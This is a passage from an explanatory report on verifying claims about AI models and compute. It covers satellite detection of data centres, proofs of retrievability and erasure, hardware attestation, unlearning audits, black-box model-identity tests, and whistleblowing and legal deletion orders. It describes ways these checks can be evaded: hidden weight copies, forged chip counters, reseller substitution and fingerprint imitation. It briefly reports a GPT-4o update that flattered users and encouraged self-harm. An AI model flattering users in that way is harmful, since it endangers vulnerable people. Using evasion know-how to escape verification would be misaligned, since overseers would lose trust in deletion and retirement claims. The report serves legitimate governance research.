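More efficient chips also make it important to detect smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the data centre had about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power capacity for computing in September 2026, or 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. If the existing chips stay in place, the added ones would provide nearly 4,500 per megawatt. At that density, a 10 MW site could hold about 45,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 would need little more than 2 MW, which is less than the capacity of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

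Removed chips do not become more efficient over time. If the company in the opening example moved its 10,000 H100s to one new building, they would still draw 10 MW, and the site would have a fair chance of being found by satellite. If the company instead sold them and bought the same computing power in 2028, the newer chips could be efficient enough to make the replacement cluster too small to find.

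## Whether deletion of a model can be proved

Moving the 10,000 H100s in the opening example would mean loading about 163 tonnes of servers onto lorries. The model that the company trained on them could leave in a coat pocket. A trained model is a file of weights, and its size is easy to work out:

*file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Some developers store two bytes per parameter, which doubles the file size, while others compress the weights to half a byte each, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

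The time needed to copy the file depends on the connection:

*copying time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second*

Copying one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have. It takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Satellites and electricity meters cannot detect the copying.

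Keeping a copy is also cheap. Storing several terabytes in the cloud costs a few hundred dollars a year, so even 30 years of storage costs well under a thousandth of what a developer spends on training a leading model. An owner who deletes the last copy saves almost nothing and would have to train the model again to use it, whereas unused chips take up space and lose value. An observer should therefore doubt a claim that no copy survives even more than a claim that working chips were shredded.

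### Where copies survive

| Copy | Who controls it | Why it may outlast a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The owner or a storage contractor | Their purpose is to preserve files that somebody deletes |
| Checkpoints, saved at intervals during training | The owner | The last few may be almost as capable as the finished model |
| Copies on the servers that answer users | The owner or a cloud company | A popular model runs on many servers, often in several countries |
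| Copies lent to partners or testers | The partner | The owner can ask for deletion but may have no way to check it |
| Modified versions | The owner or its customers | The weights differ, but most of the abilities remain |
| Stolen copies | The thief | The owner may not know that they exist |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Nobody has a complete list of the holders |

Even an honest owner can be wrong about having deleted everything. When a company announces that it has deleted "the model", it may mean only the finished weights, not checkpoints or modified versions.

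An owner that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies people download. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The owner of a published model can stop distributing it, which makes it harder to find, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

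### Proving that a file still exists

An owner can prove that it still has a file without showing the file to anyone. The technique is called proof of retrievability, and cryptographers developed it so that customers could check whether a storage company still held their data. One version works like this:

1. The owner divides the file into blocks and publishes a fingerprint, a short value computed from the whole file. Finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
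2. Later, a verifier picks some of the blocks at random.
3. The owner computes a short answer from those blocks, which it can do only if it has them.
4. The verifier checks the answer against the fingerprint.

Choosing blocks at random works like the auditor's sample of chips described earlier. If 1% of the file is missing, a challenge covering 460 blocks has a 99% chance of revealing the loss. More elaborate versions disclose nothing about the file's contents and let anyone check the answer.

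In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders currently cannot check that promise. A 2026 proposal would have AI laboratories regularly post a proof of retrievability for each retired model, so that people and future AI models would have a reason to trust such promises. However, a laboratory could register a file of zeros and then prove that it still had the zeros. To prevent this, an auditor could confirm that the registered file was the real model, or the laboratory could register the model's fingerprint when it first releases the model.

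Anthropic has promised to keep the files of its retired models, so those models can be at most "switched off" or "disconnected" in the table of five claims. If a company claimed to have deleted a model and then produced a valid proof of retrievability for it, the proof would refute the claim.

An owner can prove that it has a model by answering one challenge. Failing to answer shows almost nothing, because an owner that still has the file can decline to respond. To prove that no copy exists, the owner would have to account for every drive in the world that might hold one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

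### Proof of erasure, step by step

The nearest thing to a proof of deletion covers a single device. In a proof of erasure, a device shows that it has overwritten its own memory. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the idea for small devices such as wireless sensors. Their aim was to let an owner remove malicious software from a sensor without collecting it or fitting it with special security hardware. The simplest version has four steps:

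1. A verifier, which could be a laptop, generates a string of random bits exactly as long as the device's writable memory.
2. The verifier sends the string, and the device writes it over everything in its memory.
3. The device reads the string back to the verifier.
4. The verifier compares what it sent with what it received.

A perfect match means the device was holding the whole string, which left no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines this formally. At some point in every successful run, the device's entire writable memory must equal a string held by the verifier.

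The string has to be random because random data cannot be compressed. If the device secretly kept *b* bits of its old contents, it would have no room for *b* bits of the new string and would have to guess them:

*chance of passing = 1 ÷ 2<sup>b</sup>*

A device that kept 10 old bits would pass about once in a thousand attempts, and one that kept 100 would pass less than once in 10<sup>30</sup>.

Sending the whole string in both directions is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns only a short code. The device computes the code from the string, using the last part of the string, at least 128 bits long, as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device has to store everything before it can start, rather than processing each piece as it arrives and then discarding it. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the string took about 59 seconds,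 and computing the code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method.

The code can also cover a random sample of the memory instead of all of it. In one example, the verifier checks 512 of 5,120 blocks on a device that has failed to store 1% of them. The paper's formula gives a 99.4% chance of detecting this, although the paper prints 99.94%.

### Why the proof covers only one device

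The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier knows how much memory the device has, since any extra memory could hold the old contents.
- Nobody has modified the hardware. Perito and Tsudik consider only malicious software, and remark that checks of this kind are impossible in general against altered hardware.
- The device gets no help while the protocol runs. Otherwise another computer could store the string and supply the answer.
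- A small program in read-only memory carries out the steps, so that malicious software cannot change them.

These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor, because its owner wants to know the truth and the hostile software can use only the sensor's own resources. But when a company claims to have deleted a model, the company is both the owner and the one under suspicion. It chose the hardware, can add memory and controls the network.

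*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption about outside help, presenting three protocols that remain secure even if the device has an accomplice elsewhere. The verifier sends the device a series of quick challenges and times the replies. An answer from a distant accomplice would arrive too late because signals take time to travel, which is also why signal delay limits how far away a chip can be. In exchange, the protocols guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory. In an example with 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 timed challenges and a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating successfully, they guarantee that 90% of the memory is erased.

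But the timing only prevents help during the protocol. The company could copy its weights to a second drive on Monday and run a proof of erasure on the original drive on Tuesday. The original would pass because it has been overwritten, but the model would still exist on the second drive.

If the protocol's assumptions hold, a device that still contained the weights would almost certainly fail, so a pass is overwhelming evidence that this device no longer holds them. But the device would be just as likely to pass if the company had kept a copy on another drive, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that no copy is left. In the table of five claims, a proof of erasure can support "destroyed" for the named copies, but it cannot support the claim in the last row.

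Even if a device passes a memory-erasure protocol, its old data may still be recoverable. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) distinguishes this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic examination of the hardware. The protocols were designed to remove malicious software, which is harmless once it can no longer run. Permanently deleting a model requires the stricter standard.

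### From sensors to AI servers

Most of the tests so far have used tiny devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household gadgets. The devices had 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All the protocols were practical, though they sometimes took several seconds on slow devices. None was best in every setting.

Some erasure protocols would not work on a server. One has a formal security proof and erases the whole memory, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the memory size. Going from 440 kilobytes to one terabyte, about 2.3 million times as much memory, would multiply the computation by about 5 trillion. Another protocol needs far less computation for large memories, but it provably erases only 1/32 of the memory, which would leave about 970 gigabytes of a one-terabyte device outside the guarantee.

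Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes an attempt at the simple version, writing random numbers to memory and reading them back, on a tray of Nvidia H200 AI chips. The goal is to wipe all the memory in minutes without the verifier having to trust the hardware. Connection speed is one obstacle. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of working memory, which would take two and a half hours to fill at 1 gigabit per second. Filling it at 100 gigabits per second would take about 90 seconds, but would normally require the verifier's equipment to be inside the data centre or next to it, where an outside observer has no right to put it.

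The structure of modern memory also makes deletion hard to prove. Amodo found that devices do not show users exactly how their memory is laid out, and expects that a small amount may be impossible to wipe. When a user overwrites a file on a flash drive, which stores data on chips instead of spinning disks, the drive usually puts the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data in place until it needs the space. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable way to verify deletion on flash memory is to read every physical block, but rejects this as far too slow and expensive in practice.

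Drives matter more than chips for proving that a model has been deleted. Cutting the power clears a chip's working memory without any protocol, but copies on drives survive, so a proof for a whole server has to cover its drives.

Wiping the working memory is more useful in a data centre that stays open. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, includes memory wipes among the supporting measures in a system for monitoring data centres under a treaty. The main evidence would come from devices that record the traffic on the network cables:

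1. The devices give the verifier a signed fingerprint of each record, while the owner keeps the record itself.
2. The verifier later picks some of the records at random.
3. The owner submits them to a sealed computer, which checks them and discloses only what both sides agreed to disclose.

The system could identify each run of a model and detect models that were not on an approved list. If a company had promised to retire a model, the system could show that the monitored machines were no longer running it, whether or not the file still existed. That would be enough for many purposes, but the evidence would not cover machines outside the system. Cankaya also assumes continuous monitoring that amounts to inspection, covering who enters the building, which devices they touch and how the cables run.

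### What hardware can attest

Attestation replaces the random string with a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that a developer could use one to prove facts about a computing job to a regulator without revealing the model or its training data.

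A machine could certify that it had run a program that overwrote a particular drive. Like a proof of erasure, this certificate would not rule out a copy of the model elsewhere.

Complete records of chip use would be more informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a scheme in which chips produce a certificate for every job that the owner can neither suppress nor delete. If all of a company's chips worked this way, the company could show that none of them had run the model since the closing date. The scheme would not cover undeclared clusters. To close that gap, chips would have to be tamper-proof and refuse to run forbidden jobs, which the paper describes as a major technical challenge. Even then, a hidden copy could not be used but could still exist undetected, because a copy in storage runs no jobs and so produces no certificates.

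Current chips are also not secure enough for the task. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use, and that whoever controls the machine can reset or forge its activity counters. Nvidia offers a protected mode, but researchers have broken it at low cost, and the company says it is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. The owner of a data centre has unlimited physical access to its chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial manufacturers.

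Monfared and colleagues tried to measure what a chip is doing without trusting it. One of their tests checks whether data are in the chip's own memory. The verifier asks for a calculation that has to read the data at high speed, and a late answer suggests the chip fetched them from elsewhere. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proofs. Like a proof of retrievability, the test can show that particular data are present, but it can't show that a model is absent.

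### Deleting a key, and quantum certified deletion

An owner can also make a model unusable without overwriting a terabyte of data. If every stored copy is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including backups that the owner has forgotten. This is a practical way for an honest company to delete a model thoroughly, but it does not give an outsider proof of deletion. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so showing that nobody kept the key is at least as hard as showing that nobody kept the weights. The weights also have to be decrypted to run the model, and somebody may have copied them then.

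Quantum physics offers a way around the copying of keys, at least in theory. An ordinary file can be copied perfectly, but no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Quantum certified deletion uses this fact to let the holder of an encrypted message prove that it has given up the chance to read it. In outline:

1. The sender encodes random bits in single particles of light, using one of two settings for each particle and keeping the choice secret. Measuring a particle with the wrong setting gives a random result and destroys the bit.
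2. The sender uses the bits encoded with setting A to encrypt the message, and keeps the bits encoded with setting B as a check.
3. To delete the message, the holder measures every particle with setting B and returns the results.
4. The sender compares the results with the check bits. If they match, the holder has almost certainly destroyed the setting A bits, and can't decrypt the message even if it later learns which settings the sender used.

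The certificate is stronger than the others in this section because it rules out hidden copies of the encrypted message as well as the copy on one device. But it applies only to a holder who has not yet decrypted the message. Anyone who has read the message can keep a copy of it, and the certificate would still be valid.

AI models fall outside the guarantee for the same reason. Developers train them on ordinary chips and store them as ordinary files, so copies exist from the first checkpoint onwards. Encoding the weights in quantum form afterwards would not remove those copies. At most, the technique might one day let a developer send an encrypted model to a partner and later obtain proof that the partner had never opened it. The partner would need equipment to preserve quantum states while it held the model, and no data centre stores files that way.

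### Removing data from a model is a different claim

A company may also keep a model but claim to have deleted something from it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data, for example because a person has withdrawn consent. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without the data. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing weights to resemble what retraining would have produced, which takes much less computation.

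Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that nobody can verify unlearning from the weights alone. The reason lies in how training works. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how each of them would change the weights, and applies the average:

*new weights = old weights + average change suggested by the batch*

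Different batches of training examples can produce the same average change to a model's weights. In a model with a single weight, two examples that would change the weight by 2 and 4 give an average change of 3, and so do two that would change it by 1 and 5. If someone asks the developer to remove the example with a change of 4, the developer could point out that the batch with 1 and 5 leads to exactly the same weight, and claim that the model has already "unlearned" the example, without having changed the model at all.

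A complete log of the training does not solve the problem. A verifier would repeat each step in the log and accept it if the result came close enough to the recorded weights:

*distance between recorded weights and repeated weights ≤ tolerance*

The tolerance has to be above zero because different hardware gives slightly different results. A developer could replace the batches that contained the unwanted data with others with nearly the same effect, and the altered log would pass. Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements exist for the usual training method, under assumptions they consider realistic, and report finding them for standard models and datasets. It is still unclear how small the tolerance should be, and a stricter check might reject the replacements that developers can find in practice.

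They conclude that the only claim an auditor could check is that the developer carried out a particular unlearning procedure under outside scrutiny. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions of unlearning based on retraining generally cannot be audited, but proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs still depend on the removed data. The test does not try to establish how the developer trained the model.

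None of this shows that deleting a whole model is unprovable. In the unlearning case, the verifier can inspect every weight and still not know which data produced them, because several training histories can lead to the same weights. The difficulty with a deleted model is that another copy of the file may exist elsewhere, not that its history is in dispute. A company can properly remove a person's data from a model and keep running it, or destroy every copy of the model and keep the data. Unlearning therefore does not satisfy a court's or regulator's order to delete a model.

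In both cases, though, supervising the process gives better evidence than examining the result. For a whole model, the supervision has to begin before the copies spread, because an auditor who arrives on the day of the deletion has only the owner's list of copies. An auditor who had recorded every copy since the start of training could watch the company erase each one and would know if any were missing.

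## Whether a withdrawn model is still being served

Outsiders can check whether the public can still use a withdrawn model, but they cannot count the company's copies of it. The check requires few resources and nobody's permission. It covers only the services that outsiders can reach, and companies often withdraw a model from one service while keeping it on another.

### Four stages of retirement

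Developers' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), which is separate from the chat app that most people use. Retirement can therefore mean any of four things:

| Stage | What ends | What may continue | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the menu | Users of the app can no longer choose the model | Access through the API | Whether the menu still lists it |
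| Removal from the API | Requests that name the model fail | Private contracts and use by the company's own staff | Whether a request by name still works |
| End of internal use | The company stops running the model | Storage of the weights | Nothing, through public services |
| Deletion of the weights | The company erases its copies | Copies that others hold | Nothing, through public services |

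The first two stages don't establish even the weakest of the five claims in the first section, "switched off", because chips may still be running the model for somebody else. OpenAI describes a model as shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the "standard API", but adds that some developers may be able to keep using the model by buying dedicated capacity.

The stages can also come in a different order. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API well before its removal from ChatGPT, which was set for 27 June 2026. OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for 26 August and from the API for 11 December.

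A company can easily restore a model it has removed from its menu. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought the model back after some paying users said they needed more time. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026).

### What happened to GPT-5.5

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 14 October. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, the change applied to people who signed in with a ChatGPT plan, while developers could still use the model through the API.

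The documents give only indirect evidence that GPT-5.5 was removed from ChatGPT. By 31 October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* covered GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 but did not mention GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI also wrote there that the arrival of GPT-6 did not retire older models, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) contain no entry for the removal between 21 September and 30 October. A subscriber who opened the model menu on 15 October would have had better evidence than either document provides.

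The evidence about the API is clearer. On 18 November, OpenAI's list of planned API shutdowns included a preview version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, but not GPT-5.5 itself. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker, still listed GPT-5.5 as active on 26 November. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, so GPT-5.5 should stay in the API until at least late May 2027 unless safety or compliance concerns require an earlier shutdown.

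### How a black-box identity test works

Requesting a model by name shows only whether that name still works. If the request fails, the same weights may still be running under a new name, inside another product or at a reseller. If it succeeds, the company may have changed the model behind the name, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers more readable.

A black-box identity test compares behaviour instead. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model gives varied answers to the same prompt, but the pattern of variation differs between models. The test has five steps:

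1. Before the withdrawal, the observer sends the model a fixed list of prompts, many times each, and saves the outputs and settings.
2. The observer does the same with the model's successor and any other model that might resemble it.
3. After the withdrawal, the observer sends the same prompts to the suspect service, with the same settings.
4. The observer measures the distance between the old outputs and the new ones.
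5. The observer compares the result with the distance that chance alone would produce between two samples from one model.

Once a closed model is gone, nobody outside the company can collect the baseline outputs needed to test for it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled models served by Anyscale before it retired that service in August 2024. No outsider could collect those outputs today. Anyone who may later want to test for GPT-5.5 can still collect a baseline through the API. If the developer has published the weights, an observer can generate a baseline at any time, but withdrawal from one service then means little because others can still run the model.

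### Measuring the distance

Gao and colleagues used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which later audits often use as a point of comparison. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between two sets of answers is then:

*distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets*

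Suppose answers within each set, old and new, agree with each other at 10% of positions. If one model produced both sets, answers from different sets should also agree at about 10% of positions, which gives a distance near zero. If they agree at only 7%, the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.06.

To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.06, the observer pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the distance each time. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 0.06 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the service is probably not running the old model in its old form.

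Gao and colleagues tried the test with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. They set it to report a difference wrongly 5% of the time. Its median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against versions of a model that had been compressed or altered to put a hidden watermark in their text. When they compared 13 different models with one another, its power was 100% for every pair except those within Meta's Llama family, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 76%.

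They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test could show that a service's outputs differed from the original model's, but not why.

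### False alarms and misses

Gao and colleagues were looking for differences, whereas someone checking a withdrawal is looking for a match. This reverses the meaning of the two errors:

- A miss occurs when the service still runs the old model but the test reports a difference. At the setting above, this happens 5% of the time.
- A false alarm occurs when the service runs another model but the test finds no difference. If the other model is as similar as Llama 3.1 8B is to Llama 3 8B, this happens 24% of the time.

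Suppose an observer tests 100 resellers after a model's withdrawal. Five still run the old model, and 95 run a successor that is just as hard to distinguish from it. The test misses only one service in 20, so it should find about five true matches. Its false-alarm rate is 24%, so it should also produce about 23 false matches. Only about one match in six would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be about one false match, and five matches in six would be real.

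The same rates apply to a single service. If an observer were 75% confident that it had dropped the model, a match would lower that confidence to about 43% if the test had a 24% false-alarm rate, and to about 3% if the rate were 1%. The observer can estimate the false-alarm rate in advance by testing the old model against its successor while both are available.

More samples help when the settings are the same. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that the error of their test, IRIS, falls exponentially as the number of independent queries grows. Before they contact the suspect service, they use a small trial to work out how many queries an audit needs.

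### What later audits found

Later tests use more distinctive evidence than matching characters. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a trusted copy of the model. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs the copy's internal probabilities as well as its text, so an outsider could not use this test on a closed model, even with a large store of old outputs.

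*KBF* (2026) needs no copy of the model. It fingerprints a model at the edge of its knowledge, where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answers. Across 16 commercial services, the test detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 services that were running the right model. With only 16 such checks, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 17%.

IRIS prompts a model for random numbers or strings of digits. Models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. A program trained on samples of known models' answers then estimates which model produced the suspect service's answers.

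IRIS can also detect a service that sends only some requests to a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected this 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work.

The same method could estimate how often a reseller still uses a withdrawn model in place of its successor. The auditor counts answers that would be unusual for the successor:

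*share of requests sent to the old model = (rate at the service − rate for the successor) ÷ (rate for the old model − rate for the successor)*

If such answers make up 2% of the successor's output, 42% of the old model's and 14% of the reseller's, the old model's share of the reseller's output is (14 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2), or 30%. The calculation requires earlier samples of the old model and a trusted source for the successor. The developer's own service can be that source when a reseller is under suspicion, but not when the developer is.

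Resellers' labels are poor evidence that a withdrawn model is still running, because a reseller may be selling a different model under that name. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resale services in which about 45.8% failed a fingerprint check. One service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

### The same model with different settings

Most of these audits are designed to protect customers from cheap substitutes, so they treat a compressed copy as cheating. For checking a withdrawal, however, the old model is still being served if customers get a compressed copy of it, and a test that labels the copy "different" fails to detect this.

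Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* how often legitimate changes to settings mislead the tests. They ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest coding service might use. Some added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the provider puts before the user's request. Others switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning or used lower-precision weights. All six existing methods they tried wrongly reported a different model in at least one configuration. Gao and colleagues' test, the rank test and IRIS did so every time reasoning was off. The knowledge-boundary test did so in 67.5% of audits when reasoning was on.

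Even with Lu and colleagues' own measurements, 68.6% of audits produced a false report of a different model when the baseline came from the default configuration alone, compared with 1.4% when it came from all nine configurations. With the single baseline, using four batches of tasks instead of one raised the average error across the published models they tested from 23.7% to 37.0%, because the change of settings is detected more reliably in a larger sample.

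CertClaim collects a baseline for the model in every configuration that the provider may use. It combines several kinds of evidence and accepts that the model is the same only if a single configuration explains all the evidence. In trials with eight claimed models, it almost always ranked substitutes as more suspicious than honest services. An observer would need to collect all these baselines before the model was withdrawn, and could still fail to recognise the model if the provider later used a system prompt that none of them covered.

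Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, can also hide a match. Using IRIS, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of services in which two companies offered the same model, and found a difference in 14. They attribute this to quantisation and to differences in the low-level software that runs on the chips. A withdrawn model's outputs may therefore differ from the baseline if it moves to another host.

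Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights. Gao and colleagues' test detected this change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the extra training was on computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. The test could therefore miss a withdrawn model that is still in use in modified form.

### Successors that resemble the old model

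Developers sometimes train a new model on an older one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and this can produce a false match. The new model can pick up the older one's typical wording and errors, so it might match the baseline even though nobody is running the old weights.

Successor models vary in how closely they resemble their predecessors. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 was close to Llama 3, but that a preview version of GPT-4 was not close to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lu and colleagues point out that fingerprinting methods, which look for the nearest known model, tend to identify a derivative as its parent. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that models with similar designs or training can behave so alike that tests based only on outputs have limited robustness. A provider can also train a weaker model to imitate another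 model's fingerprint, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite.

An observer who sampled the successor's outputs before the withdrawal can more easily distinguish a surviving model from an imitation. If the suspect service's outputs are much closer to the old model's than to the successor's on several kinds of test, the service is probably still running the old model. If they are about equally close to both, the observer cannot tell.

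### What a match or its absence proves

A reliable match is strong evidence that the service is still running the old model, and so counts against a claim that every copy is gone. The match does not show who holds the copy, because a reseller may be passing requests on to the developer or another company.

If a well-prepared test finds no match, the observer has some evidence that the service was not using the model at the time. The test does not cover private use. A company could remove a model from every public service and still use it every day to write software or to produce training data for its successor. If a customer has dedicated capacity, only that customer can test it. The test also cannot detect stored copies, because they produce no outputs, and a model that the company withheld before release has no earlier public outputs to compare with.

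## Insiders, company statements and legal orders

If the company in the opening example has kept one copy of its model for only its own researchers to use, none of the outside checks described so far would identify that copy. The only direct evidence may come from someone who made it, runs it or has seen it in use.

Three of the six main approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need no new technology because they depend on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. Insiders may also know about attempts to defeat the technical methods. But outside observers can't require anyone to give an interview, so most of them depend on insiders who choose to speak, company announcements, and documents the company is legally required to produce.

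### How likely it is that somebody reports

Let *n* be the number of people who know that a claim is false, and *p* the chance that any one of them reports it. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, so:

*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

Suppose 300 people, including technicians, electricians, guards and suppliers, know that a supposedly closed cluster is still running. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95%. If only five people know about a surviving copy of the weights, the chance is about 5%. Each of the five would need a 45% chance of reporting to bring that chance to 95%.

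Under the rule in the first section, silence from the large site favours closure by a likelihood ratio of about 20, while silence from the five favours deletion by a ratio of about 1.05, which is almost no evidence.

Developing a leading model takes hundreds of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But most contributors would not know whether a copy of the model had survived. Only those who know count towards *n*, so *n* may be as low as one.

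The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently. Colleagues have the same employer, and they may have signed the same confidentiality agreement or hold shares that a scandal would make worthless. Suppose there is an even chance that these pressures silence everyone, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of a report from the 300 falls from 95% to 50%. It would still be 50% if 3,000 people knew. The likelihood ratio of silence falls from 20 to 2.

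Insiders can also be mistaken. If each of the 300 people had a 0.1% chance of reporting a violation that had not happened, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false report. Even if a running cluster were certain to be reported, a report would be less than four times as likely as it would be if the cluster were closed. A report that names a building, a server or a date is more useful because others can check it.

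*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a violator could involve only a small group of closely vetted people, and that AI may reduce the number of staff a developer needs. If automation cut the staff from 300 to 30, the chance that at least one of them would report a violation would fall from 95% to 26%, even if each decided independently.

### What the law offers a whistleblower

Rewards and legal protection are meant to raise *p*. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million, a fifth of the bank's $415 million settlement. An employee who revealed that an AI company had lied about a shutdown could qualify for an SEC reward only if the lie broke securities law, for example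 by misleading investors.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of leading AI developers who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to managers. It covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, so it would not cover an electrician at the data centre. It offers no reward. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors and protect people who report serious dangers from AI even if no law has been broken.

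The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It protects them from retaliation if they report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act was due to add breaches of its own rules to the list from 2 August 2026. The directive does not require rewards. It protects someone who goes to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

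The biggest gap in both places is false statements that break no law. A company that voluntarily promised to delete a model but kept a backup may not have breached the AI Act, and an employee who reveals the backup could be sued for disclosing trade secrets. These laws also steer reports towards regulators, who may keep them confidential for years, so a lack of public reports does not show that nobody has reported anything.

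Employees of a foreign government's secret programme have even less protection. Wasil and colleagues think a determined violator might stop staff from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a remedy, but an outside observer lacks the access to conduct them.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can legally require a company to delete a model and punish it for lying about the deletion. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began ordering companies to delete models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The aim was to stop companies from profiting from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. Deleting the data alone would not have done this, because a model trained on them remains useful.

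The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, shows how such an order works. The company had to delete three kinds of material:

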